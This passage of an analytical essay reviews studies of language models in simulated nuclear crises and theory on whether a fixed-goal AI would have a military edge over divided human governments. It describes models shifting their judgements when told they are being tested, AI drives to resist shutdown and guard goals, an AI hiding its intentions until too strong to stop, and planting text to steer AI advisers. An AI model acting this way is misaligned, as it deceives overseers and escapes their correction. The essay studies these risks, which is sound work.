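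Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect that when an AI solves a problem well, a clever enemy will change the problem. Suppose an army's system finds almost every enemy gun, and the enemy moves its guns into hospital courtyards. The system still finds them, but the army now has to decide how many patients it is willing to endanger to destroy one, and its allies may disagree. Enemies would have good reason to exploit such disagreements, so Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI could make wars longer and less decisive.

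### Does the argument apply to systems that read?

Language models learn from a vast amount of text, including histories, memoirs and works of strategy, so they don't need thousands of comparable wars with known results. They can also put values on outcomes. A model asked how many soldiers' lives a province is worth can produce a number and a page of reasons, which meets Goldfarb and Lindsay's definition of judgement. Lindsay's later article, which discusses ChatGPT at length, still describes value judgements as something AI can't make.

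A narrower claim would be easier to defend, that a model's ranking of outcomes does not settle a dispute unless someone with authority adopts it. A minister's ranking counts because she holds an office and has to answer for the result, however good the opposing arguments, and no improvement in AI changes that. An adviser without authority can still be valuable if its advice reflects the situation and would be the same if the minister asked again tomorrow. Several researchers have used simulated wars to test whether this is true of language models.

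### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put language models in charge of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other side's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from 30 actions described in words and could not see the number Payne had given each one, which ranged from −95 for complete surrender, through 450 for a first tactical nuclear strike, to 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

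After each turn, the simulation moved territory towards the side that had acted more forcefully. A lead of five points won the game outright. Otherwise, whoever held more territory at the end won. Leaving out three games in which a model played a copy of itself, the results were as follows:

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
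| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed most when games had a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175, which corresponds to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which lies between threatening the enemy's cities and issuing a final warning. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two resulted from simulated accidents, which occasionally raised a model's action by a few steps.

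Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their positions before the crisis, which accounted for 6.9% of all choices.

### What were the models trying to achieve?

Payne's instructions described the stakes of each crisis but did not specify a state's ultimate goal. He assumed that it was security, perhaps with territory or power as a stand-in, but notes that the code did not make this explicit. The models supplied different goals. In one game without a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that its objective included "keeping nuclear thresholds distant". In another, Claude wrote that it would accept a high risk of escalation because looking like a declining power would be a strategic disaster.

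GPT-5.2 won none of its four games, which shows that it lost territory but not that it chose badly. When it played a copy of itself in a dispute over alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The simulation still recorded a winner and a loser, but a government whose main aim was to avoid nuclear war would have called the result a success for both. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's caution comes from training on human ratings, the method behind reward models, but he acknowledges that an outsider can't prove this.

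The briefings also make the absence of concessions less surprising. One warned leaders that backing down would make their allies defect. Another, about an expected nuclear attack, said failing to strike first "means certain destruction". Under the simulation's rules, conceding would also have meant losing territory. The models may have accepted the stakes they were given, which is a weakness in an adviser if the briefing is wrong. Payne had no human players for comparison, so his study can't show whether people would have conceded more.

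The deadline result has a similar problem, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios. In one, defeat would mean prison or execution for the leader, and GPT-5.2 may have reacted to that instead of to the deadline. A cleaner test would run every scenario both with and without a deadline. GPT-5.2 also played only 12 games. If its six wins had fallen at random among them, it would have lost all four games without a deadline about 3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but other differences between the scenarios could still account for the result. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the study had not been peer-reviewed.

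One of the games fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's warning about enemies who change the problem. Claude forecast its opponents' actions most accurately, with an average error of 85 points. In a 12-turn standoff with GPT-5.2, it was almost four points ahead by turn 11, and in its notes it interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude's forecasts were good until GPT-5.2 departed from its earlier behavior, threatened Claude's cities and won.

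### Earlier simulations and newer models

Payne's study followed two from 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the first, in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict. All five models escalated, without a predictable pattern. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that escalation was less common than peaceful action, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. In the second study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected the models' choices.

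Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight newer models make consistent choices on nuclear policy. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, they wrote 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, none with a correct answer, and gave each model every version of every scenario five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Z.ai's GLM) of their answers. Seven of the eight chose these options most often when advising North Korea, although the situation was otherwise identical. Jensen and colleagues point out that such a difference may be strategically appropriate.

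A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time. Even a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would be unanimous in only about 44% of cases (0.85⁵). But if every prompt worked that way, at least four of the five answers would agree in 84% of cases, and the actual figure was 67%. The models must therefore have been fairly consistent on some prompts and much less so on others. A minister who asked a question once could not tell from the answer how consistent the model was on that question.

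These rates look low beside Payne's results, but a crisis involves many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a system with an independent 8% chance each turn of choosing a nuclear threat or strike would have a 74% chance of doing so at least once in 16 turns. Jensen and colleagues did not run crises over several turns, so their results don't show whether newer models would also refuse to concede.

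The way a question is framed can also determine whether a model answers it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested models on an invented conflict over a resource called "oranium" between two countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused when asked directly whether to launch. When the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models chose an action and gave reasons. Jensen and colleagues report that the study also found some models recommended a strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

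### One sentence changes the priorities

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) measured how much weight models give to different considerations. He asked 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, to imagine leading a country that was considering a war to change another government's policy. Analysts had rated five features of the war as low or high, which gives 32 combinations. Each model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100 for each combination, ten times with the basic instructions and ten times with this sentence added at the beginning: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

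The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop for every model. The sentence also changed what the ratings depended on. The table shows how much a high forecast raised or lowered the ratings compared with a low one, in standard deviations of each model's ratings under the same instructions.

| Forecast | Basic instructions | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | +1.14 | +0.79 |
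| Domestic support | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| Civilian victims | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| Military victims | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Economic cost | −0.29 | −0.08 |

With the basic instructions, the models on average preferred a war that was likely to succeed but would kill many civilians to an otherwise identical one that was unlikely to succeed but would kill few. The difference was 1.14 − 0.81 = 0.33. With the added sentence, they preferred the second war by 0.88 − 0.79 = 0.09. That is close to a tie, but the earlier preference was gone, even though the facts about both wars were the same.

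The models mostly gave less weight to success and domestic support, and also to soldiers' deaths and economic cost. They did not clearly become more concerned about civilians, since the change in that row is small enough to be due to chance. Chupilkin warns against reading the low ratings as evidence that the models are safe for military use, and says his results don't establish deception.

A defender of the models could say the added sentence was information about what the questioner wanted. A general-purpose system is supposed to take its priorities from its instructions, and a human official who knew that an examiner cared about ethics would probably also answer differently. But this defence concedes Goldfarb and Lindsay's main point, that the payoffs come from whoever writes the instructions. In practice, a cabinet secretary drafting a question for an AI adviser could shift its priorities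 by accident, and an enemy might do so deliberately by planting text that analysts are likely to feed into the system.

### Unclear instructions

People rarely state their goals completely, so an adviser needs to notice what is missing and ask about it. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues had a simulated user reveal the instructions for tasks such as writing code one piece at a time. On average, the 15 models tested performed 39% worse than when they received the full instructions at once. They often answered too early and then built on their wrong guesses. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put all the pieces into one message, so the models could do the tasks but handled the gradual explanation badly.

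Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues found something similar in 2025 with programming agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. They gave the agents bug reports with details removed. The models had trouble telling these reports from complete ones, but their work improved considerably when they asked the user for information.

A system can also lose track of a goal that nobody has changed. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and then exposed them to pressure to pursue something else. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, but every model drifted to some extent. Newer models may do better on all these tests because developers can train for them. Each task has a right answer, so researchers can score a model's question by whether it helped.

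Disputed aims are harder, because no single user can supply the missing information. Suppose an AI adviser asks the cabinet whether the war is meant to destroy the enemy's guns or return the refugees. The defence minister will give one answer and the interior minister the other. The question may still be worth asking, since it could reveal a disagreement the ministers had avoided, but the adviser still won't know what to do next.

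### The developers' rules on contested questions

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec asks its models to weigh the harm a wrong guess could do against the inconvenience of asking a question. On subjects where people disagree, the models should describe the significant views fairly, especially those backed by reliable evidence, and not push their own agenda. The exception is serious violations of human rights, which the models should call wrong.

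In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people with very different beliefs. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and not volunteer its opinions on the most divisive ones. This reticence applies when people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

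These rules resemble Goldfarb and Lindsay's division of labour. A model that followed them would tell the cabinet the probable losses and expense of pursuing each aim and leave the choice to the ministers. But the companies wrote the rules mainly for conversations with the public, where a balanced answer is often enough. An agent carrying out a plan needs one aim to act on. Even a balanced briefing requires some judgement, since its writer decides which options to include and how much space to give each.

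The companies have also tried to measure balance. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a test of 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for help on the same subject from opposing political viewpoints. An AI grader compared the two answers for qualities such as depth and willingness to engage, and rated Claude Opus 4.1 even-handed on 95% of the pairs. A high score means that a model treats the two sides alike, which matters to a cabinet whose members suspect the adviser of favouring a rival, but a model could get the same score by being equally unhelpful to both.

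### Good reasons and good choices

The language models in these studies write fluently about strategy, but their choices don't always follow from what they write. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and in the same turn threatened the enemy's cities. In several games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 recognised that its opponents were exploiting its restraint but kept holding back. Payne also found evidence that the models' reasoning influenced their choices. For example, Claude never chose all-out nuclear war, which matched the limit it had set in writing.

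Even without an agreed right answer, researchers can check whether a model's advice responds to relevant facts and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. The models Chupilkin tested did well on relevant facts, since on average they were more willing to fight when success was likely and less willing when more people would die. They did much worse at ignoring irrelevant details, unless the sentence added to test this counts as an instruction. In Jensen and colleagues' study, repeated runs often disagreed when only the order of the options changed.

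People are inconsistent too. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that the majority choice between the same two health programmes changed depending on whether the description counted lives saved or deaths. Neither Chupilkin nor Jensen and colleagues gave their questions to human officials, so their results don't show that models are less consistent than officials. Models are easier to check, though, because researchers can ask a model the same question 100 times in separate sessions, while an official would remember her earlier answers.

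Jensen and colleagues recommend asking repeatedly, shuffling the options and changing the countries involved. A cabinet could do the same with its own question and also reword it. If the system recommends destroying the guns in 19 of 20 versions, the ministers can be fairly confident that the recommendation does not depend on the phrasing. The interior minister could still reject it without making a mistake, because she cares more about getting the refugees home.

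## Does an AI with one fixed goal have an edge over divided opponents?

The ministers who cannot choose between destroying the guns and returning the refugees might one day face an opponent with no such dispute. Writers on advanced AI often imagine a fixed-goal AI, a hypothetical system with an unchanging final goal and no factions to argue over it. Suppose such a system commands an army, and its goal is to hold as much of a river basin as it can. Its human neighbours may never agree on what victory over it would mean, but it can compare any two outcomes by how much of the basin it would hold, so the lack of a win condition would be a problem only for the humans.

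The AI would still lack most of what AlphaZero had. Its goal ranks outcomes, but it has to find out which actions lead to them, and it can't learn this by fighting millions of wars, as AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself. A fixed goal would therefore make it steadier than its opponents without making it more skilful.

### What steadiness is worth

Suppose a democracy is fighting the AI and votes every four years. If each election has an even chance of producing a government that will accept the AI's terms, the chance that the country is still fighting after three elections is 0.5³, or one in eight. An AI that can hold out for 12 years would therefore probably get its terms without winning a battle. Patient human governments already try to outlast their opponents' elected leaders, as Russia may be doing with the United States.

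The AI could also exploit disagreements within a government. The cabinet with three equal factions, in which every aim loses to another by two votes to one, would be especially vulnerable. Suppose the cabinet is working to return the refugees and the AI runs the only railway. In exchange for a border village, the AI offers trains to carry troops against the enemy's guns instead. Defence and finance prefer that aim, so the cabinet agrees. For a second village, the AI offers trains to bring the army home and end the war, and interior and finance agree. For a third, it offers trains to return the refugees, and defence and interior agree. The cabinet has then given up three villages and returned to its original aim.

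The trick works only if each majority cares more about the change it gets than about the village it loses. A rule against reopening decisions for a year would stop it, and governments that lose villages this way have a strong reason to adopt one.

### Guarding the goal and gathering power

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot would resist attempts to switch it off, because it can't play chess while off. It would also protect its goal from tampering, because it would play less chess with a different goal. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot also seeks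 money for chess books and tutors.

According to an IEET article on his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that protecting its goal matters more to an AI than surviving. Whether an AI needs to survive depends on its goal, since a copy or successor might pursue it just as well, but almost any goal is more likely to be achieved if something keeps pursuing it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow tested this reasoning by asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found a bias towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave less to chance. But he did not think the agent would be more likely than not to seek survival or gather resources. Critics reply that his models include no actions comparable to gathering resources, which is useful because it improves an agent's position for later choices.

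Omohundro and Bostrom argue that some resources are useful for almost any goal. If they are right, a fixed-goal AI could measure its progress every day by counting its money, processors and power stations. Generals have no such intermediate measure, and it may take decades to learn whether a war achieved its purpose. The AI's daily measure is the best reason to think it could learn from experience even if its final goal were far away.

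Counting resources is a flawed proxy for progress, because the count can rise while the goal gets further away. Suppose the AI buys a third of the power stations in the basin. Its resource count rises until the neighbours notice, nationalise the stations and become suspicious of everything else it owns. The value of resources also depends on the goal. An AI that wants to hold the basin can do much of that by force. If it wanted the inhabitants to accept its rule willingly, it would face the same problem as the Americans in Vietnam, who were far richer than their enemy but struggled to win popular support.

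### Threats that nobody can take back

A negotiator who can't retreat may do better than one who can. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Thomas Schelling concluded that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it has fewer options, but the enemy now knows that it will not withdraw.

An AI might be able to commit itself to a threat by editing its own goals. Omohundro, who credited the idea to Carl Shulman, described a system that adds a desire for retribution to its goals and shows the change to its opponent. Suppose a neighbour could gain 10 by seizing a depot, and that if the AI retaliated, the AI would lose a further 4 and the neighbour would lose 15. Retaliation would not bring the depot back, so an AI that cared only about its holdings would not retaliate, and a neighbour that knew this would take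 the depot. If the AI had changed its goals so that retaliation was worth 6 to it, it would gain 2 by retaliating. A neighbour that had seen the change would expect to lose 5 overall and would leave the depot alone.

This method works only if the neighbour can inspect and understand the AI's goals, which nobody can yet do reliably. If bandits took the depot and the AI mistakenly blamed the neighbour, it would give up 4 to inflict a loss of 15 on a country that had done nothing. The method also requires the AI to change its goal, so an AI with a truly fixed goal would have to bind itself in some other way, such as by handing the decision to a device that it can't switch off.

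The ability to change its goals could also make an AI's promises credible. The IEET article notes that, according to Bostrom, an agent might change its final goals so that partners would trust it. An AI that could verifiably make keeping a treaty one of its goals would have solved the commitment problem on its side. That would be a considerable advantage, but an AI with a fixed goal couldn't gain it this way.

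### What refusing to settle costs

In the earlier example of a disputed province, A had a 0.6 chance of winning a war that would cost it 0.1 and B 0.15. If A is the AI, it expects 0.5 from fighting, while B would concede up to 0.75 to avoid a war. An AI that accepts only total victory would turn down as much as three-quarters of the province to fight a war worth, on average, half of it.

The refusal makes sense only if the AI values partial gains at much less than in proportion to their size. The table shows several ways an AI might value a share *x* of the province, where the whole province is worth 1. War is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.5 in every row.

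| Value of a share *x* | Value of 0.75 of the province | Smallest share worth accepting instead of war |
|---|---|---|
| √*x* | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| *x* | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| *x*² | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| *x*³ | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Nothing unless it gets everything | 0 | The whole |

Since B will concede 0.75, an AI in any of the first three rows should settle and one in the last two should fight, even though all five goals are equally fixed. An AI that wants water from the river probably belongs in one of the upper rows, because half the water is worth a good deal. An AI that wants certainty that nobody can ever switch it off may belong near the bottom, because a single surviving opponent could be able to do so.

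If the AI is known to refuse every settlement, B will fight on, because it can expect 0.25 from fighting and nothing from surrender. Other countries that would have stayed out of a quarrel over one province may join B if they expect the AI to attack them next. If their help lowers the AI's chance of victory to 0.4, war is worth only 0.3 to the AI. It could hide its intentions by pretending to negotiate, but then it would lose whatever it gains from a reputation for never giving in.

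An AI with a fixed goal may be willing to settle and still find that nobody trusts it. Countries sometimes stop wanting what they once fought over. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 in which Alsace changed hands, and neither government now wants to move the border. A country that makes peace with another can hope for such a change, but it has to assume that an AI whose goal never changes will demand the rest of what it wants as soon as it is strong enough.

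Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human power. He thinks war would be more likely between them than between two states, for three reasons.

1. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do, so the two sides are likely to disagree about who would win.
2. AI systems may improve quickly and in jumps, which would make any bargain out of date.
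3. The two sides may lack the focal points that help human enemies to limit a war. AI systems may have no cities or civilians to spare in return for sparing ours.

None of these reasons depends on the AI's goal being fixed. Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities. He adds that giving AI systems territory could make them more like human states and so provide some of the missing focal points, and that giving them a role in democratic institutions might also promote peace.

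### When division at home helps a negotiator

Other people who can reject a deal give the river basin's human governments one bargaining tool that the AI lacks. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreigners at one table and with parties, ministries and interest groups at another, and a deal has to be acceptable at both. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the set of deals a leader could get ratified at home.

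In the province example, the AI and B's government could settle on any share between 0.5 and 0.75 for the AI. Suppose that B's parliament must approve the deal and will reject anything above 0.6. The AI can then get at most 0.6, however hard it bargains, so the parliament's limit has strengthened B's bargaining position. But if the parliament rejects anything above 0.45, no deal is possible, and both sides go to war and do worse.

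Domestic divisions can give a negotiator leverage or prevent a deal. While the United States was negotiating the treaty to hand over the Panama Canal, the secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept it. Before the Falklands War of 1982, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but one capital or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons. Putnam thought war became virtually inevitable once there was clearly no agreement that both sides could get accepted at home.

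Division can also make a country easier to reach a deal with. Suppose that 45% of voters want deal A and would rather have no deal than deal B, while another 45% want B and would rather have no deal than A. The remaining 10% prefer B to A but would take either over no deal. Either deal would then pass with 55% of the vote. If instead 90% wanted A and would rather have no deal than B, only A would pass. But the division also gives the country's opponent more room to choose between the deals.

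An AI could use such divisions, because foreign pressure often works through people who already want the same policy. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised extra government spending and tax cuts worth 1% of its national income. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately wanted this, but the finance ministry, his coalition partner and the central bank's leaders opposed it. The summit let him publicly accept a policy he could not have got through alone. Similarly, the AI might offer the interior minister something her colleagues would never have agreed to without the AI's involvement.

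Human negotiators are poor at reading other countries' domestic politics. Putnam found that the governments at the 1978 Bonn summit usually misjudged each other's. An AI that read foreign factions accurately would have a real advantage, but that advantage wouldn't depend on the AI having a fixed goal.

Putnam also thought that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship bargain from a weaker position, because they can't credibly claim that pressure at home rules out a bad deal. An AI with no constituents would have the same weakness. It could try to make up for this by limiting its own options, an example of Schelling's point that in bargaining "weakness is often strength".

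### Do united countries win more wars?

If unity were a large advantage in war, dictatorships should have a better record than democracies, which argue in public and change their leaders. Many people have expected this. *Democracy and Victory* (Desch 2002) quotes John F. Kennedy's view that democracy is at a disadvantage against a system "built primarily for war".

The record doesn't support Kennedy. *How Democracies and Autocracies Fight Wars*, an article in the magazine Hungarian Conservative that draws on Correlates of War data, reports that democracies won 75% of the wars they fought between 1816 and 1990. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, in their 2002 book *Democracies at War*, put the figure at 93% for wars that democracies started, against about 60% for other governments. Part of their explanation is that elected leaders are likely to lose office if they lose a war, so they start only wars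 they expect to win, and that open debate gives them better information about their chances. On this account, internal opposition helps democracies by keeping them out of wars they would lose.

Alexander Downes's *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009) challenged that explanation by reanalysing the data. Reiter and Stam had left out wars that ended in a draw and had counted countries that joined a war later as original participants. Once Downes included draws and treated the latecomers separately, democracies were not significantly more likely to win. He also pointed to Lyndon Johnson, who sent ground troops to Vietnam in 1965 despite serious doubts that they could win, partly because he feared the political damage of losing the country.

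Counting draws can make a large difference to win rates. Suppose democracies fight 40 wars, winning 24, losing 8 and drawing 8. They win 75% of the wars with a clear winner but only 60% of all their wars. Reiter and Stam replied the same year in *Correspondence*, an exchange with Downes.

Scholars disagree about whether democracies do better in war than other governments or about the same. Desch's subtitle, *Why Regime Type Hardly Matters*, states the second view. Neither view supports the argument that unity is an advantage, which would require dictatorships to do better.

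Concentrating power in one person has not given states a clear advantage in war, but states are a poor test of what a fixed-goal AI could do because none has ever been as united as such an AI is assumed to be. Dictators have rivals, generals who might overthrow them, and aims that change with events, so a dictatorship is only somewhat more united than a democracy. Democracies have also tended to be richer and to have powerful allies, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of unity.

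### Do real systems have fixed goals?

An AI with a fixed final goal can still change its plans. The AI that wants the river basin could aim for a dam this year and a canal the next, or give up a town to save its army, as Clausewitz advised governments to do. Bostrom's argument covers only final goals, and an intelligent agent should change its intermediate aims whenever it learns something useful.

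This also makes the AI less different from human governments. Many of the changes that make governments look inconsistent are changes of plan, which the AI would make too. The AI would avoid changes in goals, such as those brought by a new cabinet that cares more about refugees than guns. Whether that is an advantage depends on who is judging. By the old cabinet's standards the new one has given up, but the new one may be glad to have stopped fighting for something it no longer thinks is worth it.

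Today's AI systems don't have final goals of this kind. Goldstein notes that an AI acquires its goals indirectly through training, so they may differ from what its developers intended and produce unexpected behaviour in a new situation. The language models in Payne's nuclear crises had to supply their own aims. One added sentence changed how much weight Chupilkin's models gave to success in war. Every agent that Arike and colleagues tested drifted from its goal to some extent. Developers also retrain and replace their models regularly, so an update could change the priorities of a model that a ministry relied on for advice.

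Omohundro expected more capable systems to become more consistent. He argued that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources, as the cabinet did when it gave up three villages to end where it started. Competitors can exploit such an agent, which pressures it to remove the inconsistency. Omohundro acknowledged that competition removes only weaknesses that somebody is exploiting, but he thought that an AI able to modify itself would look for all the others too, as long as fixing them did not take too many resources.

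Omohundro's argument gives more reason to expect an AI to have consistent preferences than to expect it to have any particular goal. An AI could make its preferences consistent and end up with a goal that nobody, including the AI, would have predicted. It could also settle on a goal that makes it harmless as an opponent. He gives the example of a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can raise the number directly and stop playing chess. An AI commander with a register of captured towns might stop fighting for the same reason.

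Even a fixed goal may not keep an AI united once it makes copies of itself. Omohundro expected AI systems to spread copies widely for protection. He also expected each copy to usually want to preserve itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. If a copy running the northern army were unsure whether the copy in the south had been tampered with, the two would face a commitment problem despite having the same goal. The northern copy might hold back some of its forces in case it had to fight the southern one, much as rival generals do.

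### Would the advantage be decisive?

The strongest claims about AI and victory are that it could give one side a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the argument that advanced AI would produce new weapons and cyberattacks, perhaps including attacks that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. It also quotes Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 that a state with a monopoly on such AI could reshape world affairs "on its own terms".

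Others doubt that the lead would be large enough to be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over countries with today's systems, but argues that it might not over rivals only slightly behind. A small lead could grow if each AI helped build a better one, unless each step brought smaller gains than the last, and nobody knows which will happen. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a demanding definition of decisive advantage, the ability to get one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. It says it is "not at all clear" that this is possible.

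These writers mostly have in mind a state that controls an AI, but the bargaining model also applies to an AI with its own goal. A player that refuses every settlement can lose at most the width of the bargaining range, which was 0.25 in the province example. Suppose instead that the AI is strong enough to have a 0.98 chance of winning, and that war would cost it 0.01 and its enemy 0.02. It expects 0.97 from war and could get at most the whole province, worth 1, by agreement, so it can lose no more than 0.03 by refusing to settle.

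An AI with one fixed goal would lose a lot by refusing to compromise with an equal, but almost nothing by refusing to compromise with a much weaker opponent. It would beat the weaker opponent because of its strength, and a human government with the same strength could win too, even if its aims changed. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* leaves out such unequal cases because the stronger side wouldn't bargain, just as people don't bargain with the ants whose hills they step on. A reader commenting on the paper's online introduction compared an AI catastrophe to a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with, rather than to a conflict with far more capable rivals.

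The most dangerous period may come before anyone has a decisive advantage, because rivals have a reason to act while they still can. They would fear what *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling", in which a state with such an advantage uses it to destroy their country. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that countries falling behind will consider sabotage and even missile strikes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the mere possibility of taking over the world could set off an intense arms race, in which people might lose control of AI. It quotes Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which doesn't specify what the winner would win.

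A fixed-goal AI that expected its rivals to attack early would have good reason to look harmless until it was too strong to stop. States, by contrast, can sometimes gain by stopping together. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a joint moratorium on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at almost all economically useful work) need not be against a state's own interest. Each state would still have to check that the others had stopped, and there is no reliable way to do that yet.
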